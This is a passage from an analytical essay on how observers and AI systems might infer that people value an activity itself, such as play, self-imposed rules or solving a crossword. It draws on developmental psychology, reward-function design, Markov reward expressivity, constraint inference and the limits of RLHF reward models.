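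The second experiment, with 62 adults, tested whether the movements had to look intentional. When Tim was awake, 14 of 30 people said that moving was his goal. When he was asleep and a machine pushed him along the same path, none of 30 did. Schachner and Carey also asked what Tim was keeping secret, which nobody could tell from the video. No one gave his movements as the secret, so people who have no better answer do not simply describe what they saw.

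In the third experiment, 154 adults saw Tim holding a star near a box with a star on it. None of the 30 who saw him hop only towards the box said that moving was his goal. In four other versions he also hopped away from the box, and between 10 and 13 of every 30 viewers said he just wanted to hop about. This answer was no more common when he hopped more or ended up where he began. The answer depended on his path being a poor way to reach the box. Even so, between 12 and 16 of every 30 viewers gave him an external goal. One suggested that Tim wanted to put the star in the box but got scared when he came too close.

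### Why people try other explanations first

Schachner and Carey explain these results with Bayesian inverse planning. Any sequence of movements could be somebody's goal, so an observer has to divide the prior probability of movement-based goals among a vast number of them, and each gets very little. An external goal also predicts more specific movements than a general desire to move, so it gains more support when both fit what the person does.

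Suppose Tim makes six moves, each a jump, a slide to the left or a slide to the right. There are 729 possible sequences. If movement-based goals have a total prior of 0.20, split evenly among the sequences, each has a prior of about 0.00027. If sorting balls has a prior of 0.10 and would lead to exactly the moves he makes, it ends up about 365 times as probable as the goal of making those moves. If there are no balls, and external goals, with a total prior of 0.80, would lead to his moves only once in 100,000 times, the probability that he wanted to make those moves is about 97 per cent.

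An observer who spreads prior probability thinly over the many activities a person could value won't conclude that people want to do everything they do, including slipping in the mud. But giving every activity an equal share demands too much evidence for familiar pastimes. Many more people enjoy walking up hills than enjoy Tim's routine, so an observer should need less evidence to believe that a hill walker likes walking.

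Nobody who saw Tim sorting balls said that he wanted to jump, and they had no reason to. But an observer who considers movement-based goals only when the result fails to explain someone's actions will overlook people who enjoy doing something efficiently. A woodworker who enjoys working with sharp chisels and no wasted strokes would seem to want only the chair.

Unlike Tim, a man making coffee in a Moka pot gets a useful result in a roundabout way. Schachner and Carey expect people to see two goals in such an action, performing the movements and achieving the result. That would come close to recognising added value, but the inefficient movements in their experiments never achieved anything else, so they did not test this case. A movement-based goal also differs from process value, since a soldier on parade intends to march in step but may hate marching.

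### How children recognise play and do it themselves

In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) asked whether young children use inefficiency to recognise play. In their first experiment, 24 children aged three to six heard three stories, each about two characters with the same task. In one story, both characters had to fetch a key from a box, and one ran straight to it while the other hopped there in a spiral. In another, one character pressed a single lift button and the other pressed all fifteen. When asked who was playing, 14 children chose the inefficient character every time, and nine did so in two of the three stories.

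Chu and Schulz call this evidence only suggestive. The children had to choose one of two characters, so they may have been ruling out the efficient one instead of recognising play in the other. They might have picked the same character if asked who was naughty or silly. The inefficient actions were also more eye-catching, and the experimenter in the room knew which answer the researchers expected.

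The second experiment tested what children do themselves. Each of 38 four- and five-year-olds fetched stickers and pencils, one as a favour to the experimenter and the other as a game. The stickers were in the middle of a spiral of dots on a carpet. The pencils were in a cup on a low desk, with others stuck high on the wall. Seven children chose a harder way when helping, and 25 did when playing. The difference was clear for the stickers, where none of the 19 helpers took a detour and 12 of the 19 players did. For the pencils, 7 of 19 helpers and 13 of 19 players chose the harder way, a difference that could be due to chance.

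Children might be more efficient when acting for other people than for themselves, so the third experiment had them look for things they could use themselves, such as a ball to roll down a ramp. The ball could be in a single drawer on one side of the room or in one of twelve on the other. A similar task used toys with two and eight buttons. Chu and Schulz ran the experiment twice, with 40 four- and five-year-olds each time. When the children needed the object, 9 in the first group and 10 in the second started with the larger set, compared with 24 and 30 who chose it when deciding where to play hide-and-seek.

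Most of them knew that the larger set was the harder choice. Before they started the game, the experimenter asked which set would be easier if they really wanted to find the object, and about three-quarters named the smaller one. Three-year-olds usually chose the larger set whether or not they were playing, and they could not reliably say which was easier.

These results fit the idea that children at play want the search as well as the ball, since hide-and-seek with one drawer is over almost at once. However, the experimenter asked children to find something in one case and where they wanted to play in the other. Chu and Schulz accept that the results may partly reflect how children understand the words "play" and "game", but they doubt this is the whole explanation.

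### Efficiency within a self-imposed rule

Children who chose a harder way then followed it carefully. All 13 who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it. Of the 12 who took a roundabout route to the stickers, 11 kept to the spiral, though several went round it more than once. Among 22 children who chose the eight-button toy and needed more than one try, 18 pressed the buttons in order. Chu and Schulz call such actions "conditionally efficient", meaning efficient within a constraint that people have needlessly imposed on themselves, as when a runner takes the shortest legal line around a bend.

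The pattern of someone's choices could help an observer tell play from noise. Someone who acts at random should be inefficient throughout, while a player makes one odd choice and then a series of sensible ones. Suppose a child on the spiral passes ten places where she could cut across to the stickers. If she chooses at random each time, the probability that she stays on the path at all ten is about 0.001. If she has decided to follow the spiral and makes a mistake 5 per cent of the time, it is about 0.60. An observer who starts with a 1 per cent chance that she has decided to follow the spiral should raise it to about 86 per cent after one trip on which she stays on the path at all ten. The observer learned much less from three whole walks up the hill when noise was the alternative, because the observer recorded only which path the walker chose.

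The experiments also count against the idea that the child always picks what is worse for her. Such a child would keep wandering off and might never reach the stickers, but every child got what they were looking for.

Conditional efficiency can't show why someone has accepted a constraint. A child who thought the carpet between the dots was wet would keep to the spiral just as carefully. None of the children who fetched the stickers as a favour took the spiral, so nothing in the room required it. An observer can also miss a rule. Chu and Schulz point out that a child who had decided to open every other drawer would look inefficient to anyone who did not know her plan.

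The experiments show that children at play are conditionally efficient, but they don't show that observers look for this efficiency when judging whether someone is playing. To test this, researchers could show people one character who follows a spiral exactly and another who staggers about, then ask which one is playing.

### Signals, rituals and copied steps

Inefficient movements can also be messages. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed people a moving dot that represented someone walking, and asked whether the walker was trying to communicate with an observer overhead. The further a path departed from the shortest route, the more communicative people thought it was, with a correlation of 0.80. Repeating a movement strengthened the impression. When the researchers added borders that gave the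 walker a reason to take the same paths, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7.

Royka and colleagues also built a model that adds up how likely a movement would be under each possible physical goal. If the total is very low, the model treats the movement as communicative. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.77. The model can distinguish an inefficient path that still fits wanting an object, such as a zigzag towards it, from a path that fits no destination.

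A repeated path could be a signal to someone else or a dance. Royka and colleagues asked participants about communication, while Schachner and Carey mentioned no audience, and their participants gave explanations that were mostly about movement. In a control study where communication was unlikely, people had little trouble finding other explanations for the same paths. An observer therefore needs to know whether the person thinks anyone is watching. *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication* also describes evidence that inefficient actions can signal particular intentions to a partner.

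Doing the same inefficient thing as someone else can show a social bond. In *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, Bas and Mascaro (2023) showed 32 fifteen-month-olds animated shapes with eyes. One shape took a winding route because the walls of a maze forced it to, and another took the same route across open space. A third shape followed each of these two in turn for half the infants, and only watched them for the other half.

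Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. When the third shape had only watched, infants looked for an average of 17.5 seconds if it later joined the inefficient shape and 10.1 seconds if it joined the efficient one. This suggests they expected it to prefer the efficient shape. When it had followed both, the pattern reversed, and infants looked for 14.0 seconds if it joined the inefficient shape and 21.4 seconds if it joined the efficient one.

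Bas and Mascaro reason that people who take the same pointless detour have probably influenced each other, since they are less likely to choose it independently than the shortest route. Copying a detour also takes extra effort, so it suggests that the follower trusts or values the leader. The study was small, with 16 infants in each group, and tested only path-following. The infants may also have noticed that the inefficient path had an unpredictable shape without judging its efficiency.

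Members of a walking club who take the long path every Sunday may want to belong to the club more than they want the walk. An observer could get some evidence by checking whether a member also takes the path alone, though someone can want both. Rituals resemble conditional value in one way, because a ceremony that people rush through with short cuts may not count as the ceremony. But a person may perform every step correctly out of duty, without enjoying it.

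Children also copy actions that contribute nothing to the result, which psychologists call over-imitation. Some children seem to think the extra actions are necessary. Schachner and Carey suggest that others copy the movements because they see them as part of the goal. They cite an experiment in which infants watched an adult make a toy mouse hop across a table. The infants copied the hopping much more often when the mouse stopped at an empty spot than when it went into a toy house.

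A cook who turns her baking tin three times because her grandmother did may believe the cake needs it, or she may do it to remember her grandmother. If she stops after learning that it makes no difference to the cake, she probably did it because she thought the cake needed it.

Someone may also keep doing an activity because they have already chosen to do it. *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism* (Chu, 2023) describes experiments in which adults and children stuck with goals they had chosen even when easier ones were available. Refusing an easier alternative halfway through a task is therefore weaker evidence of process value than choosing the harder option at the start.

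### Predicting what people will enjoy

An observer who recognises play still doesn't know how much the player enjoys it. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) describes a model called the Intuitive Gamer, which runs quick, simple simulations of an unfamiliar game. The researchers compared the model with 246 people's ratings of how much fun games would be, given before playing them. The ratings were related to how balanced a game was, how much it rewarded thinking and how long it lasted, which are all features of the play rather than of what the winner gets.

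The model was much less successful with games that people had made up themselves. *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process* (2025) found almost no relationship between its predictions and inventors' ratings of their own games. The inventors had been asked to invent a fun game, so they may have rated their games too generously.

For *What makes people think a puzzle is fun to solve?*, Chu, Zheng and Fan (2025) had 124 adults each try eight puzzles from Sokoban, a computer game in which players push boxes onto marked squares, and rate how enjoyable they were. Features such as a puzzle's size and solution length explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in enjoyment. People agreed with one another enough that a perfect model could have explained about 72 per cent.

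What happened during the attempt was more informative. People enjoyed puzzles more when they solved them. They preferred solved puzzles that had taken fewer moves, but unsolved puzzles on which they had made more moves. A model that treats effort only as something to avoid can explain the preference for quick solutions, but not the greater enjoyment of longer failed attempts. Those attempts may have been more fun because they were longer, or people may have kept trying because they were having fun.

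The best level of difficulty is also hard to determine. *Leveling up fun* used nearly 1.8 million votes on levels of three video games to test the theory that people have most fun at intermediate difficulty. Chu and colleagues found some support for this in votes on 442 online Sokoban puzzles. The most popular puzzles were those that players completed about 73 per cent of the time, but difficulty explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in votes. In their own experiment, people enjoyed harder puzzles less. Most participants were new to Sokoban and had only five minutes for each puzzle, so they may have wanted easier ones than regular players would.

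People who watch a game can have different tastes from those who play it. Chou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What makes an action sequence enjoyable to watch?*, showed 864 people short clips of a game in which a player steers through gaps between obstacles. Viewers preferred clips in which the course looked harder, while the danger of crashing made no clear difference. An AI system that learned what is fun from spectators might therefore choose puzzles that are too hard for the person solving them.

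### What a machine could borrow

A goal inference system needs a way to represent the rules that players set themselves. For *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), researchers asked people to invent single-player games and translated them into short programs. Each program scores a whole sequence of states and actions, so it could award a child a point for fetching stickers only if the child stayed on a spiral.

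The system also has to find the right rule among a huge number of possibilities. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a method that generates plausible goals from observations, then keeps those that best explain the person's actions as rational. The dots on the carpet could suggest following the spiral, so the system would not have to consider every possible route. However, the researchers tested the method on a word game with blocks, not on people taking a long way round for fun.

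The system could then check how closely the person keeps to the rule, and whether she drops it when she urgently needs the result. A mountaineer who would never take a helicopter on her own climbs might take one to rescue a friend. This check requires observing the person both when the result is urgent and when it isn't, and an assistant may see someone only at leisure.

The experiments also made the problem easier than it would be for an assistant. Chu and Schulz told children when to play, but an assistant would have to work out when someone is playing. Schachner and Carey used short cartoons of movements with no useful product, but a hobby can last for years and produce useful things, such as chairs. Chu and colleagues leave open whether observers can tell from how someone approaches a puzzle whether they are enjoying it or getting frustrated, and suggest this could matter when choosing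 what hints to give.

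## Writing the value of an activity into a reward function

An AI system that infers that a walker may enjoy walking still needs a reward function that assigns value to the walking. To write one, its designers first have to decide what counts as an outcome.

### Two kinds of outcome

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen argues that preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who makes the choice. He distinguishes a culmination outcome, which is only the final state, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how that state came about and who chose it.

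*On "Consequentialism" and the Capability Approach* (Qizilbash, 2021) discusses Sen's comparison of someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both are badly nourished, so the culmination outcomes look the same. The comprehensive outcomes differ because only the first person chose not to eat. Qizilbash uses this distinction to explain why scholars disagree about whether Sen's own theory is based only on outcomes. It is if outcomes include people's freedom to choose, but not if they are only end states.

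In these terms, an outcome-only model gives value only to culmination outcomes. A model can include process value by describing outcomes more fully, and there are several ways to do this.

### From end states to whole histories

Let h stand for a history, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T of states and actions from beginning to end. The simplest reward function looks only at the last state:

U(h) = v(s_T)

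This is enough for a commuter who wants to be at the office, or for the man in Suits's labyrinth if he only wants to get out. The next function adds a value for each action:

U(h) = v(s_T) + Σ q(s_t, a_t)

Here q(s_t, a_t) is the value of taking action a_t in state s_t. Many outcome-only models already contain this term but make it negative for every action, to represent effort. If q is positive for packing a Moka pot or walking along a ridge, the function represents added value. It can also represent a stroll with no destination, for which v is zero.

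Rewarding actions can easily go wrong, however. If every minute of sanding earns a point, the best plan is to sand forever, which few woodworkers would want. Points for each step can also look like process value when they are not. Suppose one walker gets 10 points for reaching a summit ten steps away, and another gets 1 point for each step up and loses 1 for each step down. If every walk ends at the summit or back at home, both reward functions give 10 points for reaching the summit and 0 for returning home, so they predict the same choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains the general result that behaviour alone cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only in this way. The second walker loses all her points if she goes home, whereas someone who enjoyed the walking would keep what she had gained.

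A third option is to let the reward depend on who acts, as in the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues:

U(h) = v(s_T) + Σ q(s_t, a_tᴴ, a_tᴿ)

The reward can depend on both the human's action, a_tᴴ, and the robot's, a_tᴿ. A cook might get a point for making the sauce herself and none if the robot makes it, but lose nothing if the robot chops the onions. Someone who likes cooking in company could get points only when they and the robot are both working.

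None of these functions can make the value of the summit depend on how the mountaineer got there, unless the state already records it. The most general function gives a value to the history as a whole:

U(h) = u(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T)

This can represent conditional value, because it can give points for reaching the summit only if the climber made the whole ascent on foot. In golf, it can count the ball as in the hole only if the player used a club for every shot.

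### Two reward functions for the same walk

In the earlier summit example, the summit is worth 10 points, the long walk is worth 4 in itself, and the effort costs 3 points on the long path and 1 on the short one. Suppose a cable car also goes to the top and takes no effort. Two reward functions for the walker are:

A(h) = 10 × top + 4 × long − effort

C(h) = 10 × top × foot + 4 × long − effort

The variable "top" is 1 if she reaches the summit, "long" is 1 if she takes the long path, and "foot" is 1 if she walks all the way. Each variable is otherwise 0. Function A gives the walk added value. Function C also makes the summit's value conditional on walking there, by either path.

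| Way up | Value under A | Value under C |
|---|---|---|
| Long path | 11 | 11 |
| Short path | 9 | 9 |
| Cable car | 10 | 0 |

Both functions predict that she will choose the long path over the short one with probability 0.88 at β = 1, so no number of observed choices between these two paths can show which function is right. But the difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to give her a cable-car ticket.

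Offering her the cable car alongside the paths helps the observer only a little in telling A from C. Under A, she would still walk about 76 per cent of the time, because she likes the long path even more than the ride. If the observer starts with equal belief in A and C, one refusal of the cable car raises the probability of C to only 57 per cent, and ten refusals in a row raise it to 94 per cent.

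The walker's choice is more informative on a day when a landslide has closed both paths. If staying at home is worth 0 points, under A she will almost certainly take the cable car, while under C she doesn't care whether she rides or stays at home. Staying at home once therefore raises the probability of C above 99.9 per cent, and riding once lowers it to 33 per cent.

### What a reward for single steps cannot express

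Researchers usually work with Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of histories. For each kind, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One of their counterexamples has only two states and two actions, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. Suppose a walker climbs two hills in turn, each with a ridge path and a forest path. She wants variety, so she would like to take one of each, in either order.

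Suppose the ridge and forest paths are worth r₁ and f₁ points on the first hill, and r₂ and f₂ on the second. The two varied walks score r₁ + f₂ and f₁ + r₂, and the two repetitive walks score r₁ + r₂ and f₁ + f₂. Each pair of scores adds up to r₁ + f₁ + r₂ + f₂, so the varied walks cannot both score higher than the repetitive ones, whatever the four numbers are.

Abel and colleagues give another example in which an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. Rules that players make up for themselves can work like this. For example, a child may let herself start on any colour of paving stone but then have to keep to that colour.

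Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and found that Markov rewards almost always failed to express some of them. Markov rewards could express a smaller share of the sets when the policies in each set were less alike. People don't choose their activities at random, so these experiments don't show how often the problem arises with real activities.

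### Adding memory to the state

The walker who wants variety is easy to represent if the state includes which path she took on the first hill. "On the second hill after the ridge" and "on the second hill after the forest" are different states, so the reward function can give her a point for taking the forest path after the ridge or the ridge path after the forest.

This memory makes the reward function harder to learn. If the system learns each value separately, it has to estimate 200 values for a hill with 100 places and two possible actions at each. Recording one yes-or-no fact, such as whether the walker has come all the way on foot, doubles this to 400, and recording ten raises it to 204,800. If the state recorded every choice on a twenty-step walk with two options at each step, there would be more than a million possible histories, and most walkers would never repeat one.

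A system can store less data by remembering only the facts that matter to the reward. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) does this with automata, simple devices that track whether a condition has been met so far. The mountaineer example would need only one, which switches permanently from "on foot" to "not on foot" when she boards the cable car.

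Somebody still has to know which facts matter. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes algorithms that find these facts without being told them, for tasks such as serving food only after washing one's hands. But the learner receives the rewards, so it can detect that the same meal earns a reward on one occasion and not on another. Someone watching a mountaineer can't make that comparison, because they see only her choices and not her rewards.

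### When preferences fit a reward function

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact conditions that a person's preferences must meet for a Markov reward to represent them. The first four are standard in decision theory. She must be able to compare any two options, and her preferences must not run in a circle. Her preference between two options must not change when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. If she ranks one option between two others, some gamble on those two must be exactly as good to her as the middle one.

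These four conditions guarantee a utility function for whole histories. The reward for each new step is the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far, but calculating it can require remembering everything that has happened. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, that putting the same first step before two possible futures can weaken the preference between them but not reverse it. The walker who wants variety breaks this condition, because she prefers the forest on the second hill if she walked the ridge on the first, and the ridge if she walked the forest.

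Shrinkage can differ from step to step, which offers another way to represent the mountaineer. If boarding the cable car shrinks the value of everything afterwards to zero, reaching the summit that way is worth nothing. But this also makes the lunch she eats there worth nothing, even though she might enjoy it however she arrived.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask whether a reward ranks all policies correctly. This is a stricter standard than making the right policy best, used because an algorithm will rarely find the best policy in a complex environment. They prove that when a person has several aims, a single Markov reward can rank all policies correctly only by adding up the aims with fixed weights. A Markov reward would fail for a woodworker who judges her day by whichever went worse, the chair or her enjoyment of making it, because what she should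 do next depends on how both have gone so far.

Skalse and Abate also study tasks that depend on what someone could have done, such as an instruction always to be able to return to the starting point, whether or not one ever goes back. Sen's fasting case is similar. Two people who eat nothing all day may have identical records, but one counts as fasting because she could have eaten. A climber might likewise take more satisfaction in walking up because the cable car was running. An ordinary reward can express such a task in any one environment, but Skalse and Abate prove that, except in trivial cases, no single ordinary reward can express it in every environment. A record of states and actions is therefore a comprehensive outcome in Sen's sense only if it also includes the options the person turned down.

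### Rules as constraints

Suits's constitutive rules forbid certain means, so it is natural to model them as constraints. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a way to infer constraints from behaviour. The observer starts with a model of the environment and a simple reward, such as reaching a place quickly, and looks for the restrictions that best explain what the person did. With constraints K, the probability of a route ξ is

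P(ξ | K) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z(K) if K allows ξ, and 0 if it does not

R(ξ) is the reward for the route, and Z(K) is the sum of exp(βR) over all routes K allows. The best constraint rules out the routes the person would have been most likely to take, without ruling out any they did take.

Suppose reaching the finish of a race is worth 9 points by taxi, 8 by cutting across the infield and 6 by running round the track. With β = 1 and no constraints, an observer would expect a runner to take the track only 3.5 per cent of the time. Ruling out taxis raises this to 12 per cent, and ruling out both taxis and the infield raises it to 100 per cent. An observer who sees one runner go round the track therefore has good reason to suspect that both alternatives are forbidden.

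Scobee and Sastry tested their method on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking round an obstacle. They learned a reward from people crossing an empty space, then inferred the obstacle's location from how people walked when it was present. This is a good test of finding physical barriers, but the rules of a game are harder to find because nothing in the space marks them.

The method also tends to infer too many rules. Forbidding something the runner has never done cannot make her behaviour less likely and usually makes it more likely. Scobee and Sastry treat all sets of constraints as equally probable in advance, as does *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which builds on their work. An observer therefore needs a short list of plausible rules or a reason to stop adding them. The method can also miss a real rule because of one lapse, since it never infers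 a constraint that any demonstration breaks. If a golfer once nudges the ball with his foot, the observer can't learn that kicking is forbidden. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a less strict version, which estimates how likely a history is to be acceptable.

Constraints have an advantage over penalties when circumstances change. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a constraint keeps its effect whatever the other rewards are, but a penalty may not. If a model subtracts 5 points for taking the cable car, it will predict that a mountaineer rides up once mud makes walking hard enough.

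But a strict constraint goes too far in the other direction, since it implies that she would not take the cable car even to rescue a friend. Suits's rules only determine whether someone who uses efficient means is still playing, and don't stop anyone from using them. Function C fits this better than a penalty or a ban, because it lets her ride up for some other reason but gives her no reward for reaching the summit that way.

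Constraint inference also doesn't show where a rule comes from. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a car stays below 100 km/h because of a speed limit and accelerates slowly because of its engine. Their method treats the law and the engine alike, and would treat a rule the driver had made up for fun the same way. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns of a similar confusion. When the model leaves out part of the situation, the learned reward can absorb the person's beliefs and constraints.

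The lusory attitude creates a deeper problem for this approach, because in an ordinary constrained model, lifting a constraint can never leave someone worse off. Everything they could do before is still possible. But Suits's traveller Jones refused to sign the petition against the rule because abolishing it would have ruined his race. A model of Jones has to assign value to the rule being in force.

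### A striving player at two levels

Jones's attitude makes sense if he first chooses a contest because it is worth having, and then tries to win it. Nguyen describes striving play in much this way, but without a mathematical model. The two-level model below illustrates his idea. It is untested, and neither he nor any of the other researchers mentioned here has proposed it.

Let g be a game, including its goal and its rules. At the inner level, the player follows the policy that gives the best chance of winning:

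π_g = the policy that maximises P(win at g) within the rules of g

At the outer level, the player chooses among games by the kind of contest they lead to:

V(g) = E[quality(h) | everyone follows π_g]

Here quality(h) is whatever the player wants from the struggle, such as a close match or an absorbing problem, and it does not include winning. For Jones, the race has a high V, and the same journey without the rule would not be that race.

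The model can explain why Nguyen refuses free racquetball lessons. Let p be his chance of beating his wife, and suppose he values the closeness of a match at 40 × p × (1 − p) points. When they are evenly matched, p is 0.5 and playing is worth 10 points to him. If lessons raised p to 0.8, playing would be worth only 6.4 points, so he refuses them. An achievement player who gets 10 points for each win would expect 5 points before the lessons and 8 afterwards, so he should accept.

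The inner level explains why Nguyen still tries to win on court. If his only reward were for close matches, he would ease off whenever he was well ahead, and if it were only for winning, he would take the lessons. The two-level player does neither, because he wants to play a close match but chooses each shot to win it. The "flickering" player, who decides not to exploit a beginner's mistake, may be briefly returning to the outer level and picking a slightly different game.

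A reward function defined over whole histories could produce the same behaviour by giving points for close matches in which the player tried to win throughout. But the two-level version is easier to reuse, because an observer who learns that someone likes close contests at racquetball can apply this to chess by replacing only the goal and the rules.

The numbers in this example were chosen to produce a refusal, and kindness to his wife would explain the refusal equally well. A better test would use a computer opponent with adjustable strength, since kindness should then play no part. The model predicts that a striver who likes close matches will set the strength near his own, while an achievement player who only wants more wins will set it lower. Real players may also want something other than closeness, and an observer would have to learn what each one wants.

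### The triviality objection

Reward functions that assign value to histories are so flexible that they may explain nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann described a similar case, a reward function that rewards a person for whatever they actually do. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which is exactly what it should do under some utility function.

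Skalse and Abate note that even an ordinary Markov reward, which doesn't depend on history, can make any single policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. They therefore call it trivial to ask only whether a reward can produce the desired behaviour.

Philosophers face the same difficulty in decision theory. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains this seemingly irrational circle by saying that cities bore him, mountains frighten him, and staying at home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly. The circle disappears if "staying at home" and "staying at home like a coward" are different outcomes. Broome worries that anyone can escape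 any circle this way. Filipović's investor Herb ranks three car companies' shares in a circle because he feels differently about each one depending on what he compares it with.

Filipović considers three ways to allow Maurice's explanation without making the rule against circular preferences empty. Broome would count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier would also check the person's preferences between options that they could never choose between. Mamou would describe outcomes from the start in every detail that matters to the person. Filipović replies that Herb can pass Dreier's and Mamou's tests, and that Broome's requires a separate theory of which preferences are reasonable.

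The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* makes the related point that consistent preferences may not always amount to preferring the means that serve one's ends. An assistant needs to know those ends, so consistency alone is of little use to it.

A system that infers preferences can avoid empty explanations, which find a hidden purpose in everything a person does, by considering only a limited set of explanations. Suppose it considers only three: a walker dislikes effort, she enjoys the long path, or she chooses at random. With β = 1, each of the first two predicts that she will take her preferred path 88 per cent of the time. If she alternates between the long and short paths for ten days, this sequence has a probability of about 0.000013 under either of them and about 0.00098 under random choice. The system would therefore favour random choice by a factor of about 75.

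It may still be wrong, because she could be the walker who wants variety. A short list of explanations keeps the system from justifying every action, but also from recognising any purpose not on the list. Giving unusual purposes a low prior is safer than leaving them out, because a few observations can outweigh the prior, as two mornings with the Moka pot did in the coffee example.

Explanations are also more useful if they apply to new situations. Functions A and C both predict what the walker will do when someone offers her a cable-car ride, even if she has never seen a cable car. The function that rewards her for whatever she did yesterday doesn't. Features such as going on foot or having a close match recur in many activities, so an observer can find out if a hypothesis about them is wrong.

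This is a good reply to the triviality objection for prediction, but it doesn't explain which purposes should be on the list or how likely each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone cannot supply these assumptions. Filipović suggests that the requirements of rationality may differ between domains, and a system's priors could differ similarly. For example, it might assign a higher prior probability to someone enjoying a longer route up a hill than to someone enjoying a slower way of completing a tax return.

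## What reward models learn from ratings of finished answers

Chatbot conversations seldom show what people do with the help they get, so developers rely heavily on ratings of answers to learn what people want. The usual rating task gives raters little reason to consider what the user hoped to do themselves.

### From two answers to a score

Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) note in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that the raters who compare answers are usually paid workers rather than the chatbot's users.

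For two answers, A and B, to a prompt x, the usual formula is:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here r is the score and σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The formula is the noisy-choice rule for two options with β = 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If raters choose A over B 80 per cent of the time, the best fit puts A ahead by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points.

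A reward model's score depends only on the prompt and the answer, so if two people send the same prompt, the same answer gets the same score for both, even if one wants the task finished and the other wants to do it themselves.

### The crossword clue

Suppose a man is spending Sunday evening on a cryptic crossword and types, "Stuck on 14 across, 'Flower of London?', six letters." Answer A gives the solution, THAMES, explains that a river is a thing that flows, and offers to solve the crossing clues. Answer B suggests pronouncing "flower" differently.

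A rater comparing the two will probably choose A, which is correct, clear and complete. B seems to offer little, and the rater can't tell whether it is a good hint without knowing the solution. Reading the word THAMES spoils nothing for the rater, but it stops the man from working out the answer himself. If he accepts the offer of more solutions, he may also lose the rest of his evening's entertainment.

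A rater who does crosswords might choose B. MacIntyre argues that people without experience of a practice are poor judges of its internal goods, and this applies to raters who have never tried a crossword. Even a choice of A is hard to interpret, because the rater may think the man wants the solution or may find B lazy. Klingefjord and colleagues complain more generally that it is hard to see which values each judgement in rating data represents.

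Asking the users to choose would help, but a single score for everyone can still be misleading. Suppose three-quarters of the people who send this message only want the word, and A is worth 1 point more to them than B. The others want to solve the clue, and A is worth 5 points less to them than B. On average, A is worth half a point less than B. But if everyone follows the noisy-choice rule with β = 1, about 55 per cent of them will choose A, and the reward model will score A about 0.2 points higher than B. The solvers already choose B more than 99 per cent of the time, so an even stronger preference would hardly change the result.

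The results also depend on which answers developers ask people to compare. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, so choosing which to ask about already requires some theory of what people value. To learn whether someone values integrity, for example, a researcher has to think of asking about conflicts between truth and kindness. Similarly, a developer who only asks people to compare full solutions will learn which style they like, but not whether they wanted a solution at all.

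### Why the request leaves it out

The man could have asked for a hint, as many people do. But he may have thought it was obvious that he wanted one, since someone who only wanted a completed grid could wait for the newspaper to print it. He may also have been too absorbed in the clue to think about why he was doing the crossword, like Nguyen's striver, who isn't focused on his larger purpose while he plays.

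Someone who asks for help with a clue may not know how much help he wants. He might realize that he wanted to solve it himself only when the solution appears on the screen. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review research suggesting that people form many of their preferences as they act. They cite the philosopher John Dewey, who argued that goals emerge during an activity and that people adjust them in light of what happens.

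### What later messages could add

Longer conversations could reveal what the user left out of the first message, but only if the assistant leaves the user something to do. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the man wants to solve the clue himself, so it gives him the hint. Someone who wanted to solve it would reply with a guess 70 per cent of the time, and someone who just wanted the word would do so 10 per cent of the time. If he replies "Is it THAMES?", the probability that he wants to solve it himself rises to about 64 per cent.

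If the assistant had given the solution, both kinds of user might have thanked it and left. An assistant that always gives complete answers may therefore collect little evidence that anyone wanted less. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having a second model judge whether the task is complete, but this method would probably count the spoiled clue as a success.

Users' edits to a piece of writing can help show whether they value writing it themselves. Suppose a woman who writes short stories for pleasure asks for help with an ending, then deletes the one the assistant wrote and writes her own. She may have disliked the assistant's ending, or she may have wanted to write the ending herself. If she regularly keeps the assistant's spelling corrections but deletes its new scenes, including ones she says she likes, the second explanation becomes more likely.

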